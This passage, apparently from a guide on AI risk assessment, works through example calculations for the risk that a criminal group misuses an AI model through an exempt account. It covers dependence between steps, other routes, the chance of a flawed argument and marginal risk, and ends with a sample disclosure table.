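| Other routes add 0.3% a year | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| The argument has a 5% chance of failing, with a 10% risk if it does | | 2.2% |
| Only the marginal third counts | | 0.7% |

The reviewer can justify using a three-year period if the developer plans to sell the model for that long. The calculation treats the years as independent, which is reasonable if the company finds and closes each compromised account fairly quickly. Its result would be too low for stolen weights, because a thief can keep them.

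**Dependence.** The original 10% was an average for all would-be attackers. Suppose one group in ten is highly skilled and succeeds 55% of the time, while the others succeed 5% of the time, which averages to 10%. But skilled groups are more likely to get the account and to make a serious attempt. If they make up half of the groups that reach the last step, the success rate there is 30%. The reviewer could support this with records of comparable crimes or a laboratory trial with trained participants.

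The 0.3% for other routes might consist of 0.15% for jailbreaks, 0.1% for stolen weights and 0.05% for contractors. Each route needs a short chain with its own evidence. If the same few groups would choose the easiest route, adding the figures overstates the risk, and the yearly total could be as low as 0.3%.

**A flawed argument.** If the argument behind the 1.8% has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10% in that case, the new total is 0.95 × 1.8% + 0.05 × 10%, or 2.2%. The reviewer could base the 5% on how often the developer has had to correct earlier ratings, though there won't be many cases. The 5% should cover only mistakes that the reviewer has not already corrected, so that none are counted twice. The conditional risk is a useful guide to the 10%. If a group had an exempt account in all three years, the chance of an attack would be 6% a year, or about 17% over the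 whole period. An argument can also be only partly wrong, so 10% is defensible.

Excluding two-thirds of the total risk from the marginal risk means claiming that those attacks would have happened without this model. The reviewer should name the other tools the attackers would use and show test results for the hardest step. If only one-third of the attacks would have happened anyway, the marginal risk is 1.5%.

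The order of the corrections affects how important they look. In the table, dependence triples the yearly risk and the other routes double it. If the reviewer had added the routes first, they would have quadrupled the risk, and dependence would then have raised it by only half. Percentage points are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on the order. The routes add 0.3 points a year and dependence adds 0.2. Over three years, that is about 0.9 and 0.6 points, and the possibility of a flawed argument adds another 0.4.

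That possibility would have accounted for almost all of the risk if the rating had been very low. For a chain that gave one in a million over three years, the same 5% and 10% would raise the risk to 0.5%, five thousand times as high. The final subtraction, which removes about 1.5 points, is the largest change in the table, so the marginal claim needs at least as much evidence as the corrections that raised the risk.

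The developer could then publish the result like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Harm | A criminal group uses the model in an attack that kills 10,000 people |
| Unconditional risk | 2.2% over three years, or 220 expected deaths; "moderate" |
| Conditional risk | 6% in a year if a group has an exempt account |
| Marginal risk | 0.7% over three years, or about 70 expected deaths |
| Excluded | State weapons programmes, which a separate assessment covers |
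| Chance that the argument is wrong | 5%, with a 10% risk in that case |
| Reopens if | An exempt account reaches an outsider, or a trial shows success above 30% at the last step |
| Next review | In six months, or before the next model's release if that is sooner |

Suppose that four months later the developer discovers that a criminal group got an exempt account, though no attack followed. With the first step now certain, the conditional risk is 6% for a year's access, or 60 times the NRC's threshold for a significant event. The risk would be lower if the group had the account only briefly. The discovery also casts doubt on the 5% estimate, which implies less than a 2% chance of such a leak within four months. If the reviewer raises the probability of the first step to 10%, the risk from all routes becomes 0.9% a year, and at 50% it becomes 3.3%.
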